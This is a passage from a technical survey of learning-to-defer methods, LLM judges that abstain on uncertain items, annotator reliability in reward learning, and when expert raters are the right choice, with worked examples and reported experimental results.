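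The formula can also imply an impossible accuracy for the person. A developer can recover that accuracy from the output as q(defer)/(1 − q(defer)), but a trained model may put more than half its probability on "defer", which would imply an accuracy above 100%. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) cites later work by Verma and Nalisnick that traced unreliable estimates of expert accuracy to this formula.

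Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with simulated experts who were perfect on some classes and guessed on the others. Their method was about one percentage point more accurate on average than a baseline that compared the confidence of two separate models. With only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, the gap grew to almost eight points (70.1% against 62.3%). A model trained with an older loss never deferred to the expert.

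Another test drew the expert's answers from real crowdworkers' labels, which were right 95.2% of the time. The combined system reached 96.3% accuracy by deferring about half the images, while the two separate models reached 95.1%, no better than the crowdworkers alone.

Deferral can also treat groups less equally than either the model or the person would alone. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier, 0.03 for a simulated expert, and 0.449 when the system chose between them by comparing confidence.

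### Several experts with limited time

With several experts, the rule gives each item to the model or to one of the experts, whichever is most likely to be right. The first consistent methods for this case, by Verma and colleagues in 2023, assumed that every expert had labelled every training item, but company records more often contain one person's decision per item. Alves and colleagues therefore train a single model to predict, from an item's features and an expert's identity, whether that expert will be right. Because one model covers all the experts, data about each expert helps predict whether the others will be right.

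Alves and colleagues train the classifier separately from the deferral rule, which Mozannar and Sontag advise against. Training the two together can make the classifier less accurate on items that people will handle and more accurate on the rest, which helps if it is too simple to do well on all of them. But Alves and colleagues point out that the classifier will then do badly when those people are off work and it has to handle their items itself.

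The rule also ignores workload. If one cardiologist is better than everyone else on every item, it sends that person everything. Alves and colleagues divide the items into batches, such as a day's work, and set how many each person can take. A constraint solver then searches for the assignment within those limits that maximises the expected number of correct decisions across the batch. Like Ho and Vaughan's shadow prices, this reserves experts for the items where they improve most on the alternative.

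The researchers tested the method on simulated applications for bank accounts, some of them fraudulent, with nine simulated fraud analysts. In one of six scenarios, a missed fraud cost 1 and a false alarm 0.057. The average costs per 100 flagged applications were:

| Who decides | Cost of errors |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 |
| Best available expert, one application at a time | 3.63 |
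| Solver, whole batch | 3.4 |

Alves and colleagues report that their method cut costs by an average of 8.4%. It did significantly better than the one-at-a-time rule in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms had the lowest cost, it did no better than random assignment (0.79 against 0.80), and the model's predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than chance. The experiment also gave the classifier only about a tenth of the applications, the same share as each analyst, whereas an annotation pipeline would have its AI judge rate most items.

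Giving an expert the hardest cases could also hurt that person's performance reviews. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison between experts and provides new data for retraining.

### Stronger guarantees and cheaper training

Consistency in the sense above assumes a model flexible enough to represent any rule. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study stronger guarantees for models of a limited kind. One is realizable consistency, which means that if some model of the chosen kind has zero deferral loss, minimising the surrogate will find such a model.

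Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate doesn't have this property. When the person is right, its loss decreases as the probability of either the correct answer or "defer" rises. Those probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so the loss on that item can't fall below 2 ln 2, about 1.39, even though either choice would be right. Mao and colleagues extend a different surrogate to several experts. With one expert, that surrogate uses the sum of the two probabilities, so the loss falls to zero when they add up to 1. One version, which replaces the logarithm with 1 minus the probability, also has a bound that links how far the surrogate loss is above its minimum to the shortfall in actual decisions.

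Training data for several experts can be expensive because standard methods ask every expert about every item. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, ask at most one. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate deferral rules and handles each training item as follows:

1. Pick an expert at random.
2. Query that expert with a probability that depends on how much the remaining rules disagree about using them.
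3. Give the result a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being collected, so that rarely queried cases still count fully.
4. Drop the rules that now perform clearly worse than the best one.

On ten datasets with simulated experts, the algorithm matched the accuracy of the standard method with less than 40% of the queries. Some of that reduction is automatic, since asking at most one of two experts already halves the number of queries. The algorithm also needs the correct label of every training item in advance.

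### AI judges that pass on uncertain items

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply the reject option to AI judges that compare two responses. The user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and the method finds a confidence threshold that meets it:

1. Collect human preferences on a calibration set, which had 500 items in the main experiments.
2. Start with a very strict threshold and measure how often the judge's accepted verdicts disagree with people.
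3. Calculate an upper confidence limit on that disagreement rate.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the limit exceeds 15%.

If new items come from the same source as the calibration set, the target holds with a probability the user also chooses, which was 90% in the experiments.

The method measures confidence by prompting the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaging the results. This halved GPT-4's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its agreement with people. An item goes first to a small, cheap model and moves to a stronger one only if the first model's confidence is too low.

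On a set of real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it had to judge every item. With a target of 85% agreement, the chain of judges covered 63.2% of items and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The 36.8% of items it didn't cover got no label, because the chain ends with the strongest model rather than a person. GPT-4 made 17.5% of the evaluations.

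A developer could send the items the judges decline to people, but people find them harder too, so their ratings will be less consistent than on ordinary items. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human ratings per item. On average, 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority on items the judges accepted, compared with 81.5% on items the judges declined.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measures a judge's uncertainty by showing it the two responses in both orders and averaging its preference. Suppose a judge gives whichever response comes first a 95% chance of being better. Response A then gets 95% in one order and 5% in the other. The average is 50%, so the judge abstains, even though it looked confident each time.

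Their calibration step works like a budget. With an error limit of 10%, each correct verdict on the calibration set adds 0.1 and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The method picks the loosest threshold that leaves a balance of at least 1. The error rate among accepted verdicts is then at most 10% on average, if new items resemble the calibration items. The results on three benchmarks show how much the judge matters:

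| Benchmark | Error with no abstention, Qwen 7B / Llama 70B | Share of items accepted at the 10% limit, Qwen 7B / Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 26.9% / 24.5% | 24.6% / 54.3% |
| RewardBench | 24.3% / 13.4% | 59.4% / 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 24.9% / 19.8% | 43.0% / 58.3% |

The error rate among accepted verdicts stayed just under 10% in every case. Both judges are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which should be able to accept more items. Badshah and colleagues removed ties from the data, so the figures don't show how the method handles two equally good responses.

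Other work varies what happens to uncertain items. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) uses a preference score and abstains when it is too close to zero. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) evaluates an uncertain item in a second way before abstaining, which covers more items than abstaining immediately.

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) has an AI judge rate every item and people rate a sample. The sample includes more of the kinds of item on which the judge's ratings predict human ratings poorly. It also includes items on which the judge is confident.

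### Which uncertain items are worth a person's time

An LLM judge may be uncertain because people disagree about an item or because it can't predict what they would say. More human labels can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two by counting the judge's prediction as a certain number of human labels and adding the real labels to it. If the prediction is an even split and ten people have also split evenly, an eleventh label will change little. With no human labels, the same prediction may be badly wrong, so a label is more useful.

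Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Using expert labels on the tenth of items where the judge's ignorance seemed greatest reduced error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 when items were chosen by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels reduced it by 14.3. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with every item, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method detects specialist subjects that a judge handles badly.

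Waiting time also affects the choice. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that puts deferred questions in a queue for human experts. Each deferral lengthens later waits, so the system should defer fewer questions as the queue grows. The paper assumes that the experts are always right, which removes e(x) from the deferral rule. In the earlier example, a system built on that assumption would send the cardiology items to the generalists.

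### When nobody knows the correct label

Training a deferral rule requires knowing when the judge and the person are right. In the tests above, the correct answer was an image's class, whether an application was fraudulent, or what people preferred. Preference data usually includes only what people preferred. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes an annotator's label as a random draw from the preferences of a population.

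Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and the "correct" label comes from one randomly chosen annotator. A judge that always picks A will match that label 70% of the time, while a second annotator will match it only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The deferral rule will therefore keep the item with the judge, even if the judge is no better at assessing it. If the developer then trains a reward model on the judge's verdicts alone, the 70–30 split will appear in the training data as a unanimous preference for A.

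The problem is worse when non-experts supply the reference labels. Suppose generalists label the cardiology items and are right 60% of the time. A cardiologist who is right 90% of the time will match them on only 58% of items if their errors are independent (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). A judge that favours long answers, as the generalists do, might match them 80% of the time. The trained rule would then send cardiology items to the judge instead of the cardiologist. The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* has the same limit, because it covers only agreement with the people who labelled the calibration set.

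A developer can reduce this risk by using specialists' labels to train and calibrate the rule for specialist subjects. Where specialists disagree, collecting several labels per item would at least show how much.

### Confident errors

Every rule based on confidence fails when a judge is confidently wrong. If a judge is 95% sure that the dangerous answer to the warfarin question is better, the item never reaches a cardiologist.

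Asking a judge how confident it is offers little protection against wrong verdicts. Badshah and colleagues found that self-reported confidence scores separated right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as chance. Lail had a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra, predict the rolls of 500 imaginary three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die, and 15 when the description was detailed enough for nearly perfect predictions.

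A guaranteed error rate doesn't solve the problem, because it is an average over all accepted items. Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 items under a 10% limit. If it mislabels all 20 cardiology items and 8% of the others, its overall error rate is 9.8%, which is still within the limit.

The error can also perpetuate itself. In the system that Saketos and colleagues study, an expert supplies the correct answer only for deferred questions. If early results make the judge look reliable at some confidence level, the system stops deferring those questions and never collects the evidence that would correct the error. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of the judge's accuracy. Over a planned run of 50,000 questions, three right answers out of three give an estimate of 1%, and 100 out of 100 give 88%. The system keeps deferring until the evidence is strong, unless the queue for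 the expert gets too long.

This still won't reveal a weak subject if cardiology questions share a confidence level with thousands of easy ones. Random checks help only if they cover each subject. A random sample of 20 of the 1,000 accepted items has about a two-thirds chance of including no cardiology questions. Setting aside five checks for cardiology would expose a judge that gets every cardiology question wrong.

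### When the person also abstains

The deferral rule assumes that the person who receives an item will answer it. An annotator who may skip adds another outcome, so the rule also needs the response probability. If the platform falls back on the judge's verdict after a skip, deferring costs on average:

P(rates) × P(wrong, if they rate) + P(skips) × P(judge wrong, if they skip) + c

Suppose the judge is wrong on 40% of cardiology items, both those the annotator rates and those the annotator skips, and its verdict stands when the annotator skips. As in the earlier pool, generalists rate 20% of the cardiology items they receive and cardiologists rate 90%. If generalists are wrong on 30% of the items they rate and their time counts as 0.05 errors per item received, deferring to them gives an expected loss of 0.43 per item, more than the 0.40 from keeping the judge's verdict. If cardiologists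 are wrong on 10% of the items they rate and their time counts as 0.20, the expected loss is 0.33, so deferring to one is worthwhile.

The fallback may be worse than this calculation suggests. Jung and colleagues' results indicate that judges and people tend to struggle with the same items, so the judge is probably less accurate on items that people skip. The system has also already rejected the judge's verdict on these items as too doubtful. If the annotator skipped an item for lack of knowledge, sending it to another specialist would be better. Dropping the item avoids a bad label, but the training data then loses an item that was difficult for both the judge and the annotator.

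Skips also complicate training the deferral rule. If a developer leaves them out, the model learns how accurate annotators are on items they chose to answer and will overestimate their accuracy on the rest. If the developer counts skips as errors, the rule will send fewer items to annotators who admit when they don't know, and more to those who guess. Separately modeling how likely each annotator is to respond avoids both problems.

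## Choosing which annotator teaches a reward model

The assignment methods described earlier are designed to collect correct labels at the lowest cost. Researchers in reward learning, who usually call annotators "teachers", look instead for the person whose answer would improve the reward model most, and this is sometimes someone who makes more mistakes.

### The rationality parameter

The rationality parameter, β, lets the Bradley–Terry formula account for differences in annotators' reliability:

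P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

An annotator with β = 0 picks at random, and setting β = 1 gives the ordinary formula. If A's reward is 1.10 higher than B's, an annotator picks A 63% of the time with β = 0.5, 75% with β = 1, and 90% with β = 2.

Including β can keep guesses from distorting a reward model. In an earlier example, the fitted reward difference fell from 1.10 to 0.51 when half the ratings were coin flips. If the developer knows which annotators were guessing and sets their β to 0, each of their ratings adds 0.69 to the loss whatever the rewards are, so it doesn't affect the fit. The difference then returns to 1.10.

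The formula also assumes that mistakes happen mostly on close pairs. In Aczel and colleagues' model, an annotator instead chooses at random on a fixed share of items, however obvious the answer. When the difference is 1.10, an annotator with β = 0.5 picks the better response 63% of the time, and one who chooses at random on half the items does so 62.5% of the time. When the difference is 6, those rates are 95% and 75%.

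### When reliability depends on the question

Daniels-Koch and Freedman let each annotator's β vary with the pair they compare. They define the expertise problem as choosing annotators and questions to maximize the trained system's performance when the algorithm can't observe anyone's β and has to learn who is reliable on what.

They simulated four annotators, each most reliable when comparing clips from a particular region of a robot-control task. They then ran PEBBLE, an algorithm that trains simulated robots from comparisons, on two tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (cartpole) and making a two-legged figure walk (walker). The table gives the mean final reward and standard deviation over five runs:

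| Annotator | Pairs of clips | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Those the reward model is unsure about | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Those the reward model is unsure about | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | A mix of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the most expert annotator clearly helped on walker. On cartpole the average nearly doubled, but the spreads overlap heavily, and an ordinary t-test on five runs each gives a p-value of about 0.13.

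Some comparisons fall outside every annotator's expertise. In this experiment, all four annotators had a low β on a pair of clips from distant regions. A question about blood thinners for a pregnant patient with a mechanical heart valve may be outside the expertise of both a cardiologist and an obstetrician. Sending such a comparison to the annotator with the highest β doesn't help if that β is close to zero.

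Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such questions by pairing similar clips. This hurt performance on cartpole, possibly because comparisons between similar clips were uninformative. The simulated annotators always answered, so the experiment doesn't show whether letting them skip would have worked better.

The algorithm that chose the most expert annotator also had access to the true β values, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is impossible with real people. The experiment therefore measures how much a developer could gain from perfect knowledge of expertise, but does not solve the expertise problem.

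### Why an unreliable annotator can be more informative

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that the most reliable annotator isn't always the best one to ask. A highly reliable annotator reveals which response is better but not by how much. If a less reliable annotator picks the worse response more often when the two are close in quality, the frequency of those mistakes is evidence of the size of the gap.

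Suppose a developer already knows that A is better than B, and thinks the reward difference is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. Two kinds of annotator would pick A with these probabilities:

| | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| β = 1 | 62.2% | 88.1% |

Twenty ratings from annotators with β = 10 will probably all favour A whether the reward difference is 0.5 or 2. If they do, the probability that the difference is 0.5 falls only from 50% to 47%. Annotators with β = 1 should pick A about 12 times in 20 if the difference is 0.5, and about 18 times if it is 2. If they pick A 12 times, the probability that the difference is 0.5 rises from 50% to 99.4%.

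The advantage reverses when the developer doesn't know which response is better. If the two responses differ by 0.5, a single rating from an annotator with β = 10 has a 99.3% chance of identifying the better one, compared with 62.2% for β = 1. For the warfarin question, the developer first needs to learn which answer is dangerous, so a cardiologist should rate it first.

Barnett and colleagues built this reasoning into an algorithm. For each pair, it calculates how accurate its estimate of the rewards would be, on average, after one more answer from each annotator. It then queries the annotator with the best expected result and updates the estimate by Bayes' rule. They prove that the estimate converges on the true rewards after enough random questions if every β is positive and finite. An annotator with β = 0 provides no information, and one with an infinite β would reveal only the order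 of the rewards.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated restaurant recommender with 21 annotators, whose β values were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. It had to learn how much cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options matter to diners. Over 100 questions, it learned this more accurately than three simpler rules: always asking the most reliable annotator, always asking one with β = 1, and choosing at random. It favoured annotators with a high β at first and moved to those with lower values as its estimates became more certain.

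The method requires the developer to know each annotator's β. If the developer assumes β = 1 for someone whose β is 0.5, every difference estimated from that person's ratings is half its true size.

Mistakes also have to follow the formula. The annotator who tosses a coin on half of all items picks the better response 75% of the time when the difference is 6, but a developer who models this person with β = 0.5 will infer a difference of 2.2. Generalists who favour longer answers make mistakes that depend on length, and these may carry no information about how close two responses are in quality.

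A simpler way to learn the size of a gap is to ask a reliable annotator how much better one response is than the other, as was done for several of the preference datasets described earlier. Barnett and colleagues did not compare their method with this approach.

### Planning when to ask, and whom

Barnett and colleagues' algorithm looks only one question ahead and treats all answers as free. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds costs and longer planning. Its 2026 version describes the task as a hidden utility bandit. At each step, a system either takes an action, which earns a reward it can't see, or pays an annotator to compare two possible outcomes. Each annotator has a β and a price. The system tries to earn the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

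In the main example, a program recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. Each day it either suggests a conference, from which the student reads one paper, or asks a professor which of two types of paper is more relevant. The student reads no paper on days when the program asks the professor.

The best recommendation can depend on how much more relevant one type of paper is than another. Suppose application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. A conference with 80% application and 20% theory papers averages 6.6, and one with 20% application and 80% benchmark papers averages 5.6. If application papers had a relevance of 6 instead, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be the better choice. A perfectly reliable professor would rank application papers above benchmark papers in both cases.

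Active Teacher Selection (ATS) tracks the probability of each set of relevance scores and each mix of papers at the conferences. Before every step, it simulates many sequences of actions and questions and picks the next step with the highest average total. It can therefore stop asking when another answer wouldn't change its recommendations enough to be worth asking for.

Freedman and colleagues ran ATS 25 times on each of 20 versions of the problem, for 1,000 steps per run. ATS earned more than programs that collected feedback for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning, and it estimated the relevance scores more accurately. A version of ATS that could choose when to ask but got a random professor typically failed to find the best conference.

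The choice of professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, made these comparisons easy to win. When the professor with β = 0.01 compares papers with relevance 8 and 1, they pick the better type only 51.7% of the time. The programs with a fixed schedule had to infer relevance from this professor's answers. Choosing a professor at random also produces a guess or near-guess two times in three.

The results also provide little evidence about learning from mistakes. Even 1,000 answers about the same pair from the professor with β = 0.01 would leave a standard error of about six relevance points, so ATS can't have learned much from that professor's answers.

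The other application is a simulated vaccine trial, in which the "teachers" are symptom surveys, antigen tests and PCR tests for COVID-19. Freedman and colleagues based each teacher's accuracy and price on published data, with surveys at about $1.20 and PCR tests at $62. ATS identified the most effective vaccine while using few tests. A program that assigned treatments at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward on average because it avoided the cost of testing, but it didn't learn which vaccine worked best.

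ATS works on small problems, where a computer can track the probability of each possible set of rewards. The researchers say that a neural network reward model would need approximations. They also warn that biased estimates of β could lead a system to ask some groups less often and miss their perspectives.

### Estimating β from ratings

Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β using a pair of options when the researcher already knows which is better. If an annotator picks the better option with probability p, then β is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose cardiologists choose the safe answer to the warfarin question 90% of the time and generalists 60%. The formula gives 2.20 for cardiologists and 0.41 for generalists, so the cardiologists' β is about 5.4 times the generalists'.

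This method yields only the ratio between annotators' β values, because ratings can't separate β from the scale of the rewards. Doubling every β and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. For two simulated annotators with β values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.25, which is modest compared with 1 but 25 times the smaller value. The method also needs many independent answers to the same pair, but a real annotator who sees a pair repeatedly may remember the first answer.

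Other methods estimate β and the rewards together from ordinary ratings. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict β from information about the annotator, such as age. Their algorithm alternately adjusts the rewards and β. They allow β to be negative for people who tend to prefer the worse response. This creates another ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every β and every reward also leaves the predictions unchanged. They resolve it by assuming that part of the formula for β is known.

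Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, likewise learn rewards and worker reliability jointly from comparisons.

*RE-PO* (2025) measures reliability differently and estimates it for the 227 annotators in MultiPref. Most scored close to fully reliable, but a minority scored much lower, and this minority remained when the researchers changed their starting assumptions. As in the model of Aczel and colleagues, a low score may only reflect unusual taste.

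### Choosing conversations and annotators together

Liu and colleagues note in their survey of RLHF that many methods for choosing annotators assume a person is equally reliable in every context. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) instead gives each annotator a separate β for each topic. Its method selects a conversation (a prompt with two responses) and the annotator who will rate it together, rather than one after the other.

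The choice depends on how much information a rating would add. For the reward difference between two responses, this is:

information = β² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the annotator picks the better response. A higher β increases the first factor but pushes p towards 1, which shrinks the rest. For a reward difference of 2, the formula gives:

| β | Picks the better response | Information per rating | Ratings needed for a standard error of 0.25 |
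|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.049 | About 330 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.105 | About 150 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.071 | About 230 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.005 | About 3,000 |

For any nonzero difference in reward between two responses, a comparison is most informative when the annotator picks the better response about 92% of the time. If the current estimate of the difference is zero, every annotator's predicted chance of picking either response is 50%, and the annotator with the highest β is the most informative.

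Liu and colleagues use this formula to prove that the most rational annotator is not necessarily the most informative. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on lawyers and judges to rate answers about law. The proof doesn't establish this, because it assumes that annotators' mistakes follow the β formula. A layperson who trusts whichever answer contains more legal jargon will make mistakes that don't follow it.

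The method treats the reward as a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the prompt and response. It has to learn thousands of weights, so it must spread its questions among them. It does this with D-optimal design, a statistical technique that chooses the data expected to shrink the overall region of plausible weights the most. In practice, the method maximises the determinant of a matrix that records the information collected so far.

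Suppose there are only two weights, with 10 units of information about the first and 1 unit about the second, so the determinant is 10 × 1 = 10. A rating that adds one unit about the first weight raises the determinant to 11. A rating that adds only half a unit about the second raises it to 15, so the method collects that rating.

The full procedure is:

1. For each combination of conversation and annotator, calculate what the determinant would be after one more rating.
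2. Collect the rating that would give the highest determinant.
3. Estimate the weights again, and repeat until the budget runs out.

A faster version collects the best 50 or 100 ratings at a time.

Liu and colleagues simulated 20 annotators, five topics and a budget of 1,000 ratings. The average error in the weights was 3.30 with random choices, 2.16 when the method chose only annotators, 1.48 when it chose only conversations, and 1.25 when it chose both. Most of the improvement came from choosing conversations. The method still performed well when the researchers added random amounts to the β values it used, but they tested only overestimates.

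The main language-model experiment used human ratings from PRISM. Liu and colleagues converted the scores into 42,306 comparisons. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each group on each topic. They then trained reward models with a budget of 5,000 comparisons and had each model pick the best of two to four responses to a question. The table shows the average score that people had given the chosen responses, out of 100:

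| What the method chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and annotators | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Annotators only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Conversations only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Neither (random selection) | 68.71 | 69.27 |

Choosing both gave the best result each time, and Liu and colleagues report that its lead over every alternative was statistically significant. But it beat random selection by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. Batch size should not affect random selection, yet its two scores differ by almost 0.6 points, which suggests that chance variation is about as large as the gain. Choosing only annotators did better than random selection with batches of 50 and worse with batches of 100.

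Some gains were larger on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better response a higher score. With batches of 50, choosing both conversations and annotators instead of selecting at random raised accuracy from 79.0% to 90.6% on one set of easy instruction-following pairs. On Python code, accuracy rose only from 53.4% to 58.0%, where guessing would score 50%. With batches of 100, random selection did slightly better on Go code.

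The PRISM experiment has other limits as a test of choosing annotators. Only one person rated each comparison, so the researchers couldn't check how another group would have rated the same conversation. Estimating β also required existing ratings, which a new project would have to collect first. To fix the scale, the researchers set β to 1 for every group on one topic. Fixing the value for one group would have been enough, and fixing it for all 14 assumes the groups are equally reliable on that topic.

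Further experiments on two other datasets used three language models as the annotators. These tests show how the method handles differences between models, which may not resemble differences between people.

### What the methods assume, and the evidence from people

The four methods differ in how they describe reliability and in what a developer has to know before using them:

| Method | β varies by | Needed in advance | Costs | Ratings used in tests |
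|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expert annotator (Daniels-Koch and Freedman) | Annotator and question | True β for every question | Ignored | Simulated |
| One-step selection (Barnett and colleagues) | Annotator | True β | Ignored | Simulated |
| ATS (Freedman and colleagues) | Annotator | β, or separate data to estimate it, and prices | Separate price for each annotator | Simulated |
| Dual active learning (Liu and colleagues) | Annotator and topic | β, or earlier ratings to estimate it | Same price for every rating | Simulated, language models and PRISM |

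All four assume that annotators have the same underlying rewards and differ only in how reliably they follow them, which rules out annotators who differ in values. None lets an annotator skip a question, so a cardiologist who declines one about tax law would have to be modeled as answering it with a β near zero.

Only dual active learning was tested on ratings from real people, and a related experiment suggests that results from simulations may not carry over to them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares algorithms that choose which pairs of clips to ask about. Its main experiments use simulated labels that always favour the better clip. With crowdsourced human preferences, none of the algorithms did better than asking about random pairs. That experiment treated all the labels as coming from one annotator, so it doesn't directly test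 the choice of people. A direct test would have specialists and generalists rate the same conversations, then train reward models on different selections of their answers, but none of the four papers includes such a test.

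## When expertise is the right reason to choose a rater

A cardiologist and a patient may agree on every fact about a treatment and still disagree about whether it is worth having, because they have different values. The methods in the previous section don't account for this difference. The decision to send an item to an expert should therefore depend on what raters are asked to judge, as well as on who is most accurate.

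### Three premises and three questions

The argument for sending an item to experts has three premises:

1. One response is better than the other, by a standard that doesn't depend on who rates them.
2. Experts pick the better response more often than other people do.
3. Experts don't differ from other people in ways that should not affect the rating.

If all three conditions hold, experts should rate the item. This conclusion also depends on the assumption that ratings are meant to find the better response, not to give people a say in how a chatbot behaves.

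The reasons for choosing a rater by expertise apply to a question about a drug dose. Suppose one response gives the standard dose of a painkiller for a child and the other gives ten times as much. The overdose is wrong whoever rates it, a pharmacist is more likely to notice it than a generalist, and pharmacists' tastes and politics do not affect the answer.

Suppose a patient with advanced cancer asks whether to continue chemotherapy that is making them ill. One response encourages them to continue and the other suggests stopping. An oncologist can check what each response says about survival and side effects, but the better choice also depends on how much the patient would endure to live longer. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, reviewed 37 studies that compared the two groups. When choosing between hypothetical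 treatments, patients tended to rank health benefits higher than physicians did, and adverse effects lower.

Patients and physicians don't always differ in the same way. In one of the studies, patients with rectal cancer would accept a 20% risk of regrowth to avoid major surgery, while physicians would accept only 5%. In a study of endometrial cancer, patients wanted five-year survival to improve by 10 percentage points before they would add chemotherapy to radiotherapy, and physicians wanted 5. A lung cancer study found the same thresholds in both groups. A developer therefore can't ask doctors and apply a standard correction to their answers. Doctors may worry more about side effects because they have seen more of them, which would be a kind of expertise, but the patient has to live with the result. The third premise fails for this part of the question. The review left out studies of the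 general public, so it supports asking patients rather than any available generalist.

Suppose a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal, which is a politically contested question. One response argues that it should, and the other sets out both sides. Experts can check what each response says about existing laws. But people disagree about whether a chatbot should take a side, and no accepted standard settles this. The first premise therefore fails, and the second has nothing to apply to. The third is doubtful too. *How Bioethicists Can Contribute to Democratic Deliberation* (Saunders, 2026) discusses the "demographic objection", that knowledgeable groups are usually unlike the wider population and that this may bias their decisions. For instance, bioethicists from privileged backgrounds may overlook disadvantaged people's concerns about assisted dying.

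### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear why annotators' judgements should count, and distinguishes three possible reasons.

Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to rate. Designers can overrule any rating they disagree with.

Under the evidence model, designers use ratings to learn about something independent of the ratings. This may be a fact, such as the correct dose, or public opinion, such as what most people find offensive.

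Under the authority model, annotators act as a "mini-legislature". Who the annotators are gives designers a reason to follow their verdict, even if the designers think it is mistaken. Coyne suggests that this authority requires a random or representative sample of the population, and probably also the designers' consent to be bound by the verdict. Neither condition would usually hold for a pool of contractors hired for their availability.

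Coyne works out what each model means for selecting and checking annotators. The paper doesn't discuss skipping, but the models imply different rules for that as well:

| Role of the annotators | Whom to select | What to do about a skip | When to exclude a dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who predict it well | Ask the designers, then clarify the guidelines | When they often depart from the designers' view |
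| Give evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Send the item to someone better informed | When an independent check shows they are unreliable |
| Give evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Treat it as a missing survey answer | Never for the opinion itself |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Find out why, and remove any obstacle | Never for the opinion itself |

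In the last two cases, a developer could still exclude people who answer without reading.

Coyne associates gold questions with the extension model because designers often write the answers. But gold questions fit the evidence model equally well when the answers come from a cardiologist or a laboratory test. Checking agreement between annotators makes sense when an item has one correct answer, but not when the annotators are there to represent different views. Disagreement may be informative even among experts. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats it as part of what researchers need to understand about subjective evaluation, not only as a data-cleaning problem.

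Skipping matters most under the authority model because people who skip lose their say in the result. Suppose a representative panel is made up of two equal groups, and 70% of the first group and 35% of the second prefer response A. A wins with 52.5% of the vote. If half of the first group skips, A's share falls to 46.7% and B wins.

Doubling the weight of the first group's remaining votes would restore the original result if those who skipped think like those who didn't. This reweighting is enough if the developer only wants to estimate public opinion, but under the authority model, the people who skipped have still not taken part. Saunders describes a similar problem with randomly chosen citizens' panels. Organisers can replace a woman who declines with another woman, but the replacement may differ in race, religion or family circumstances, and quotas can't cover every combination.

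Some skips are harmless. A rater who understands the question and prefers to leave it to others has arguably had their say, much as an abstaining voter has, but one who skips because the instructions are confusing or the pay is too low has not. Expertise routing goes further than skipping because it gives everyone outside the chosen group no chance of being assigned the question. Generalists lose nothing when the question is about a drug dose, but routing a question about assisted dying to experts excludes most of the public.

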